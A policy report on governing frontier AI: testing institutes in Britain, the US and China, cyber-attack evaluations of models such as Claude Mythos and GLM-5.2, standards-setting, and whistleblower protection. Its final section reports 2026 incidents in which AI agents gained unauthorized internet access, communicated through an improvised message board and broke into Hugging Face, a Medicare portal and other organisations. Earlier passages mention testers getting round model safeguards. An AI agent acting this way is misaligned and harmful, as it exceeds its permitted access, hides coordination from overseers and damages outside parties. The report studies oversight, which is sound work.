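The Trump administration supports a light national standard but defends its freedom to intervene when it sees a security threat. It has opposed a state bill under which companies would publish their safety plans, yet it cut off every customer in the world from two models at a few hours' notice. These positions are easier to reconcile if the administration's aim is to keep control in Washington. Bullock reports that some senior officials had considered licensing advanced models as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. By June they had settled on a voluntary programme, under which the National Security Agency tests models for hacking skills before release.

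The EU defends the Commission's right to question any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, and to fine it for false or incomplete answers. The EU now also claims authority over a model that escapes from a test abroad and does damage in the EU. European officials have been less eager to use the power to withdraw a model. Withdrawal would deprive European businesses of a tool they may depend on and could start a trade dispute with the United States.

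The British government defends its testing institute. British officials can examine some models before their public release, which the European Commission cannot require. But they need the companies' agreement, and a company that expects a bad result can release its model without letting them test it.

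## Testing institutes and standards committees

A state testing institute could repeat the San Francisco developer's uplift study with its own volunteers. It might measure a gain of 12 or 40 percentage points instead of the developer's 25, and it would lose no sales by reporting either figure. If it tested competitors' models the same way, it could also tell whether 25 points is unusual. It could do this before release if the company handed over the model early enough.

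A testing institute may have no power to stop a model's release, even if it finds weaknesses. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch. Some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, but Anthropic still released the models. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Releasing a model after such a finding may be defensible if the company has fixed the weaknesses, but under British law the company itself decides whether it has fixed them.

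### Britain's institute

AISI has no founding statute. It was formed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

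An institute not established by statute depends on whoever is in office. Andy Burnham's new government has disbanded the department. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. He expected the reorganisation to take a year, long enough for about three generations of frontier models.

Members of Parliament have asked ministers more than once to give the institute legal powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered in July that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, by the regulators who already know each field. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a similar question in October by talking about the institute's scientific research. Regulating AI where people use it works badly for weapons uplift, because no regulator supervises the place where a terrorist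 uses a chatbot.

A better argument for leaving the institute without powers is that companies may show more to researchers who can't punish them. But Parliament could give it the power to demand access but not to block a release. British air accident investigators work roughly like this. They can insist on seeing the wreckage and records, but they do not ground airlines or assign blame.

The institute is well funded for its field. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts its annual budget at nearly $90 million, against $15 million for its American counterpart. In October 2026, the British government promised it an additional £120 million for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). A different body, the National Agentic Security Unit, will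 investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists a separate £40 million for that unit.

The institute also has informal influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by the American testers. The institute has been less responsive to the House of Commons, whose Business and Trade Committee complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

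### How Mythos did in a simulated attack

In April 2026 the institute published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The testers simulated a company network, called "The Last Ones", and directed the model to take it over. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete one.

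Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers there, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can handle the industrial part.

The Beijing red line on cyberattacks covers only attacks that do serious damage, and it is hard to say whether Mythos had crossed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to a network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. It also expected Mythos to do better with a larger computing budget. Such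 tests give ministers and regulators much better evidence, but someone still has to decide how much damage counts as serious.

A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise on "The Last Ones" could be luck, since if the nine successes had been spread randomly over the 20 attempts, the newer version would have got at least six of them about 18 percent of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before. A licence based on the April test would have been out of date by mid-May.

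### The American centre

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new version "pro-innovation, pro-science". Since the president's order on terminology, it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

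The centre's official duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Autonomous replication is not on the list. The centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A Chinese or European official could reasonably wonder how neutral its measurements of American models will be, since it also has to defend those models abroad.

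According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the centre examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the government announced that it would evaluate new models before release, a policy change that Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) attributes to Mythos. That same month the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

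Transformer explains that the centre receives $10 million a year from Congress, and that a $10 million loan spread over two years brings its total to about $15 million a year, the figure Lee and Hedlin use. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre. Lee and Hedlin also point out that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. That comparison is a little unfair, because the British institute spends much of its time on American models, so the British government pays for a large part of the public testing of American AI.

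In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of the American centre four days after he started. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since.

Fall's office tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department's June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Transformer found that the tests seemed to have little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. The centre employs some of the best technical experts in Washington, including Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, but neither officials nor companies are legally required to listen to them.

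In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hoped the centre would gain prominence and money. Both could happen. Testers who work near the president's advisers are more likely to be heard than Fall was in June, but they may also learn which results the advisers don't want.

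A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but would otherwise change its work little. The centre may get more leverage from an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, because companies can't ignore a large customer as easily as they can ignore advice about their safeguards. NIST says the centre will help evaluate AI at the procurement stage.

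### How GLM-5.2 did against American models

On 16 June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. The American centre downloaded them, ran the model on its own servers and finished its assessment on 8 July. It needed no permission from Z.ai or the Chinese government. For comparison, it also had versions of three American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities.

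CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two tests of hacking. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. CTF-Archive consists of hard hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench score (percent) | CTF-Archive puzzles solved (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 39 |
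| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 71 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57 | 66 |

Overall, the testers judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking or safeguards.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But when they simply set it ten tasks that involved building a working attack, it refused none of them.

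The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail, but less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model answered, not whether its answers were correct, so it cannot show weapons uplift. That would take a study with volunteers, like the one in the invented case. CAISI adds that anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so its figures are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

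CAISI (2026) released the assessment on 17 July, a month after the administration had reportedly stopped it from publishing such reports. The rule may have had exceptions, but the report was about a Chinese competitor, which may also explain why it was published.

### China's testers

China has several capable testing organisations but no central institute with a mandate of its own. Four kinds of body matter most:

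- **The China AI Safety and Development Association** is a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks. In July 2025 an official of the planning commission said that its members had set it up "with the support of the government", which Concordia AI describes as the first such public confirmation. It represents China among foreign testing institutes, but it isn't an agency.
- **The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)** is a research institute under the industry ministry. It evaluates models, advises officials and helps to write standards. It also collects examples of how companies carry out their voluntary safety commitments. The 43 practices it had published by July 2025 were fairly generic. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that month that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
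- **Shanghai AI Laboratory** has done the testing closest to the red lines. Besides weapons and self-replication, its framework covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and collusion among them.
- **The Beijing institutes** include the Beijing Academy of AI, which hosted the scientists in 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs.

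None of these institutes or committees can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Lee and Hedlin argue that many of China's best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access or inspect a company's records, while some of the government bodies with authority lack the technical skill. The US government has skilled testers, but nobody has to take their advice.

The Chinese gap looks easier to close. Officials from the internet regulator and the planning commission have already visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. The regulator could name one institute as its official tester and tell companies to cooperate, without waiting for a new law. But whichever ministry controlled that institute would gain considerable influence over the industry, and other ministries might resist.

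For now, companies are taking on some of the work. Z.ai and Concordia AI have drafted a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red according to how their developers may release them. The developer can publish a green model's weights immediately. With a yellow model, the developer releases it in stages, gives selected researchers access, or keeps it on its own servers while evaluating the weights. With a red model, the developer halts the release until a review. Lee and Hedlin regard the framework as a possible template for China. It suits the country because leading Chinese companies give away their models' weights.

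### How a standards committee writes a limit

An institute can invent a good test and still leave every company free to use a different one. A standards committee tries to settle on one method for everyone. To turn "no substantial weapons uplift" into a requirement, it would have to decide at least the following:

1. What the volunteers must attempt, and how much training they may have.
2. How many volunteers take part and how long they get.
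3. Who marks their work.
4. What gain counts as too much.
5. How to treat uncertainty.

How a committee treats the margin of error can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the limit is a gain of 20 percentage points, and a study finds a gain of 15, plus or minus 8. The model passes if the committee uses the best estimate, but fails if the committee requires the whole range, 7 to 23, to stay under the limit.

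A standard also needs legal force from somewhere. It may be advice, or a regulator may treat it as the normal way to obey a law. Here is how the main Chinese and European texts compare on the gravest risks:

| Text | Loss of control | Weapons misuse | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Warns of systems that might copy themselves, acquire resources and compete with people for control | Warns that extremists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | No |
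| China's national standard for generative AI services | No test for it | No test for it | Formally no, but officials rely on it when they review filings |
| European standards for high-risk AI systems | Deal with human oversight, including the ability to stop a system | Outside their scope | No, but following them is the easiest way to show compliance |

In 2025 the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued a framework that proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These grades could become early-warning thresholds, but they have no figures yet. The framework is most useful as a guide to what TC260 may write standards about next.

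The national standard on generative AI has the figures that the framework lacks, but they cover other risks, mainly forbidden content. Its number begins with GB/T, which marks it as a recommended standard, whereas mandatory Chinese standards begin with GB alone. In practice, though, a company that ignores the recommended tests will struggle to get its filing accepted.

In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is developing standards at the European Commission's request. They support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission has formally listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to prove that it meets the duty. Experts from companies do much of the drafting. Progress has been slow, and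 the committee missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

The request does not cover the most advanced general-purpose models, so JTC 21 has not been writing a test for weapons uplift. The code of practice deals with that risk for now, but each company still picks its own threshold. The AI Act would let a European standard for these models replace the code. That standard would be the natural place to set a common threshold, though companies that helped to write it would have an incentive to want a high one.

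### Shared tests before a political agreement

Some scientists hope that governments can agree on how to measure a danger long before they agree on what to do about it, as they did with nuclear testing. In 1976 scientists from both sides of the Cold War began to design a shared network of seismic stations to detect nuclear explosions, and they ran a large trial in 1984. States adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, with a monitoring system that built on this work. Good measurement removed one excuse for not agreeing to a ban, but it did not resolve the political disagreements, and the treaty has still not come into force.

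In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission, founded an international network of AI testing institutes. China was not among them. The network's first joint exercise that month tested one of Meta's open models on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The second tested safeguards in ten languages, and the third tested whether AI agents leak private data, commit fraud or hack. None of the three measured how much a model helps people build weapons or whether it can replicate autonomously.

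The joint work closest to the red lines involved only two allies, the United States and Britain. In late 2024 their institutes tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, including for biological and hacking skills. The developers had agreed to the tests, and the two governments were used to sharing secrets.

Small differences in testing method can change a model's results. In the American assessment of GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when the testers left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed a red line only because they had worded the question differently. Agents are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent booked the right flight. They miss serious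 mistakes the agent made along the way.

China takes part in some of this work. It sits with the United States and European countries on SC 42, the international standards committee for AI. Staff from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory also contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), alongside people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office. The paper calls for uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. The list of contributors includes nobody from the American centre. The contributors took part as individuals, so their signatures do not commit any government to use the same tests.

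The two countries already test each other's models, using overlapping tools. Shanghai AI Laboratory included American models among the 18 it rated. The American centre ran parts of its GLM-5.2 assessment on Inspect, free software from the British institute that a Chinese laboratory could also download. But access is unequal, because a Chinese tester can usually only send questions to an American company's servers, with all the safeguards on.

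Biological weapons would be a poor subject for a first joint test. Good test questions would in effect list the steps that would-be attackers find hardest, and neither government would give the other such a list. If the questions became public, developers could also train their models to do well on them.

Autonomous replication looks much more promising. Testers would need a sealed network, a few spare machines and an agreed rule for what counts as a working copy, none of which helps anyone build a weapon. Each side could test its own unreleased models domestically and publish the method, but the other side would still have to trust the reported result.

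## Whistleblower protection and insider reporting

The people who run a test know the result, even if a government misleads foreigners about it. In the invented case, a dozen employees in Hangzhou or San Francisco know about the 25-point result. If management doesn't report it, regulators will probably learn of it only if one of those employees tells them.

That employee could lose a job, a reputation and a great deal of money in company shares. Whistleblower laws usually combine several forms of protection:

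- **A safe recipient.** The law names someone the employee may tell, such as a regulator.
- **Confidentiality.** The recipient keeps the employee's name secret or never learns it.
- **A ban on retaliation.** The employer may not fire or otherwise punish the employee for the report.
- **Limits on gagging agreements.** A contract cannot prevent a protected report.
- **A reward.** The employee gets a share of any fine.

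Confidentiality does little to protect a whistleblower when only a dozen people know the secret, because management can guess who reported it. The ban on retaliation therefore matters more in a small testing team than in a bank where hundreds of people see the same accounts.

### Promises never to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and would not do so.

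The next month, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* lists the letter's four requests: that companies drop bans on criticism, create an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, allow open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets, and not retaliate against anyone who goes public after the official channels have failed.

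The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them came from legal activity. Red lines have the same problem, because a model that substantially helps people develop weapons crosses the scientists' line even though its developer may not have broken any law.

Lifelong gagging clauses persisted after the OpenAI dispute. In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's military work said that their contracts barred them from ever criticising the company. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected report, but an employee quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* thought it would intimidate people anyway. Google then told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave.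 It dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but did not change existing contracts.

### Who may report what, and to whom

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the gravest risks | A serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company |
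| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the AI Office, and in some cases the public |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Workers in any industry | Crimes, other legal breaches and dangers to health or safety, among other things | Mainly the employer or a regulator |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in Congress) | Current and former staff of AI companies | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and failures to deal with a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |

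California's protection is narrower than its supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards. An engineer from another team who happened to see the 25-point result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

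The San Francisco testers probably qualify, but the danger they report has to meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophe. They could argue that help with a biological weapon meets that threshold. They would have to decide whether to speak before knowing if a court would agree.

SB 53 helps an employee who sues. Once the employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway. Without this rule, retaliation is very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 probably would not have covered her objections, which included concerns about child safety, because they did not involve a catastrophic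 risk.

New York law can protect people who warn of a danger even if nobody has broken the law. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes how the state attorney general asked AI workers that September to use her office's secure portal, which accepts anonymous complaints.

The EU protects a wider group of people. Its AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, and legal protection against retaliation followed on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). Between those dates, existing EU law protected some informants, for example in cases involving product safety or privacy (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

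Someone who works for a developer can stay anonymous while uploading documents in any EU language and later answering the office's questions through a secure inbox. The inbox is useful because a regulator can rarely act on a single anonymous message. Members of the public must identify themselves when they use the office's separate complaints tool. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no figure for the number of reports so far.

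The weakness of the European rules is that they require a breach. A result of 25 points is not in itself a breach if the developer's own limit is 40. A tester would have a much better case if the company left the study out of the report it must send to the AI Office. Even then, European law would do little to help a tester in California get their job back.

Britain may soon extend its list of reportable wrongdoing. The government is consulting until 8 January 2027 on whether the list covers AI risks to public safety and national security, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) adds that ministers are considering rewards for corporate whistleblowers. They may also drop the requirement that people who report to a regulator believe their information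 is "substantially true", a higher standard than for reports to an employer. That change would help a tester who has one worrying result but can't prove what it means.

### The bill in Congress

No U.S. federal law yet specifically protects AI developers' staff. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied this standard to government employees for decades without requiring the danger to be catastrophic.

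The 25-point result would fall under this bill more readily than under SB 53, particularly if management had ignored it. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, but it offers whistleblowers no reward.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs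 Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The defence bill was also unsettled in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its future as uncertain. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Grassley may have to reintroduce his. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act, with its disputed freeze on state laws, also contained whistleblower protections.

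### Reporting lines and rewards in China

China has large public reporting systems, but they were designed for other dangers. The CAC, the internet regulator, runs a national centre where anyone can report illegal or harmful online content. The centre, local offices and websites together handle well over 100 million reports a year, many of them about pornography, gambling and fraud. A report about an uplift study could easily be overlooked among them.

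The 2023 Measures on generative AI let users report a service that breaks the rules. They do not create a separate channel for the developer's staff or forbid retaliation against them.

Factory workers have clearer protection. The Work Safety Law bars employers from cutting employees' pay or dismissing them for reporting safety problems. Rules from 2018 offer rewards of up to 300,000 yuan for reports of serious hazards and violations. Under rules from 2021, market regulators, who deal with matters such as unsafe food and medicines, can pay up to 1 million yuan, including to insiders. In 2019, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for whistleblower systems with generous rewards and strict protection for insiders.

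China could therefore extend a familiar policy to AI developers instead of importing a Western one. The existing workplace rules fit the Hangzhou tester poorly because they cover accidents at work, while the danger here is to people elsewhere. The sums may also be too small, since one million yuan is roughly $140,000, a small fraction of the value of the shares Kokotajlo put at risk.

Secrecy laws limit whom the tester can tell. If officials treat the model or the study as a state secret, passing it to someone without authorisation is an offence. Since 2021, China's criminal law has also made it a specific offence to illegally give trade secrets to foreign organisations, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. Reporting to the responsible Chinese authority is much safer than speaking to a journalist or a foreign researcher.

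Even a warning to colleagues can be risky. In December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told fellow doctors in a private chat about patients with a dangerous new illness. The police reprimanded him for spreading untrue statements. They withdrew the reprimand after an official investigation, but by then he had died of COVID-19. An AI tester in Hangzhou who remembers this case may wait for permission before warning anyone.

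### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

The American insiders who attracted the most attention in 2026 spoke to the public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The Reuters report *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) links his resignation to growing alarm about AI. Senators were then discussing a law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

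Coxon's contribution is hard to judge because the leaders of the largest AI companies were calling for a slower pace at about the same time. A general warning can help get a law passed, but a regulator cannot use it to determine which model to examine.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is relevant to the enforcement of red lines. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that it came two days after the company's president signed the White House accord. The researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

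Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators examining the attack. Balesni said a company representative told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of a technical error and had reported it within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and is one of Sayidali's co-authors, objects that the company gave no further evidence. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it can also use a vague secrecy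 policy to get rid of critics.

Whoever is right in the dispute, the accord has a gap. The signatories agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators, who will depend on staff to tell them where to look. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators as recipients. Grassley's bill does not fill the gap either. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting employees who give safety information to an approved auditor, even if it includes trade secrets.

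### What finance and aviation show

Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has been able to pay informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. It received about 3,000 tips in the 2012 financial year and more than 18,000 in 2023. Part of the increase must come from publicity, and many tips lead nowhere, so these figures alone don't show that the programme exposes more fraud.

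A 2010 study of large American corporate frauds by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in healthcare, where informants can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, but only 14 percent in other industries. It found no similar rise in reporting after a 2002 law that strengthened protection without offering rewards. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the study suggests that a ban on retaliation may not be enough to get employees to report.

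Rewards are harder to arrange for red lines, because there may be no fine to share with the informant. Even if California paid informants at the SEC's rates, the maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53 would yield a reward of only $100,000 to $300,000. The Justice Department announced new incentives for whistleblowers on 1 October 2026, according to Townhall's *Let Whistleblowers Whistle* (2026), but they are part of a campaign against fraud. They might therefore help an employee whose company lied about its safety tests, but not obviously one whose company built a dangerous model without deceiving anyone.

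Aviation relies on a different incentive. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme the following year.

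NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing their lessons. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and no crime or accident was involved. Pilots, controllers and others now send NASA around 100,000 reports a year. This suggests that who receives a report can matter as much as how the reporter is protected. But removing every identifying detail from a report about AI could defeat its purpose, because an authority has to know which release to stop.

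### Secrets that a rival could use

Critics of insider reporting worry that a well-meaning employee could reveal a training method to a rival state, or that a spy could pose as a whistleblower. The 25-point study is itself sensitive because it may show which parts of making a weapon the model explains best.

These reasons justify controlling who receives a report, but employees still need a protected channel. The tester can tell an official that the model exceeded the threshold without handing over the questions or the weights, and officials with security clearance can examine the details later. An employee with no safe recipient is more likely to go to a journalist. Insider reports can also protect secrets by revealing security failures that management may be embarrassed to admit. Grassley's bill covers failures that could let foreigners steal AI technology.

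American law already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This exception is little help if the dangerous model is legal. Extending it to serious dangers would answer much of the objection without letting anyone publish secrets.

### When the recipient wants the model to succeed

Even if employees can report a danger safely, doing so may be useless if the recipient also sponsors the developer. Chinese city governments invest in AI companies. In 2025, for example, funds owned by Hangzhou invested in Zhipu. A Hangzhou employee who reported a danger to local officials might be asking them to damage their own investment. National regulators are more distant from the company, but they also serve a government that wants Chinese AI to succeed.

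The American government has a similar conflict, since it buys AI for its armed forces and wants American companies to stay ahead. President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Although the order applies to companies rather than individual whistleblowers, it could make employees wonder how independent a report to Congress would be.

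The best protection against this problem is to let staff report to several recipients with different interests. American employees can go to a state attorney general, who may belong to the opposing party, and Grassley's bill would also protect those who report to Congress. A federal law that overrode state laws could remove some of these options. China could let staff report directly to a central authority instead of a local one, but that authority would still answer to the same leadership. The European Commission is less beholden to American and Chinese developers, though it also wants European businesses to have access to good models.

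### Reports that cross a border

Employees of American and Chinese developers that supply models in Europe can already contact an EU regulator, because the EU's whistleblower tool is open to people who work with such companies wherever they live. The EU did not need American or Chinese approval to offer it. But an American who sent controlled technical data to the EU could break export law, and a Chinese engineer could be prosecuted for revealing secrets.

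The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a bolder proposal for nuclear disarmament, under which each state would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report treaty violations to an international body. Governments have shown little enthusiasm for having their citizens put a treaty first. Israel imprisoned the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he described its weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986.

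China would almost certainly refuse a similar duty for AI, since it treats control over information as a matter of national security. The United States would probably refuse too, because it opposes international control of AI and fears losing secrets to China. Each might accept a rule that employees report to their own government, which then decides what to tell others. That would help when a company hides a danger from its government, but not when the government helps hide it.

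Both governments could still promise laws that give AI developers' staff a protected reporting channel at home. Foreign governments could easily check whether such a law existed, but would find it much harder to learn whether anyone dared to use the channel.

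## What the agent breakouts of 2026 showed about detection and response

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed cases of unauthorized internet access and an AI agent using an improvised message board. More than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As in the invented case, a few employees had seen a worrying result early. But the managers in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

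OpenAI later discovered that one of its agents had also entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* adds that Meta had reported a breach by early September. The best-documented cases compare as follows:

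| Case | Date | Who noticed or first reported it | Who learned of it, and when | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | The public on 16 July; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | Pauses in training, inquiries in Congress, a lawsuit by California |
| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | The Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach | An apology, a parliamentary hearing, a task force |
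| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic | The public on 30 July | A pause in some tests and training, questions from the EU |
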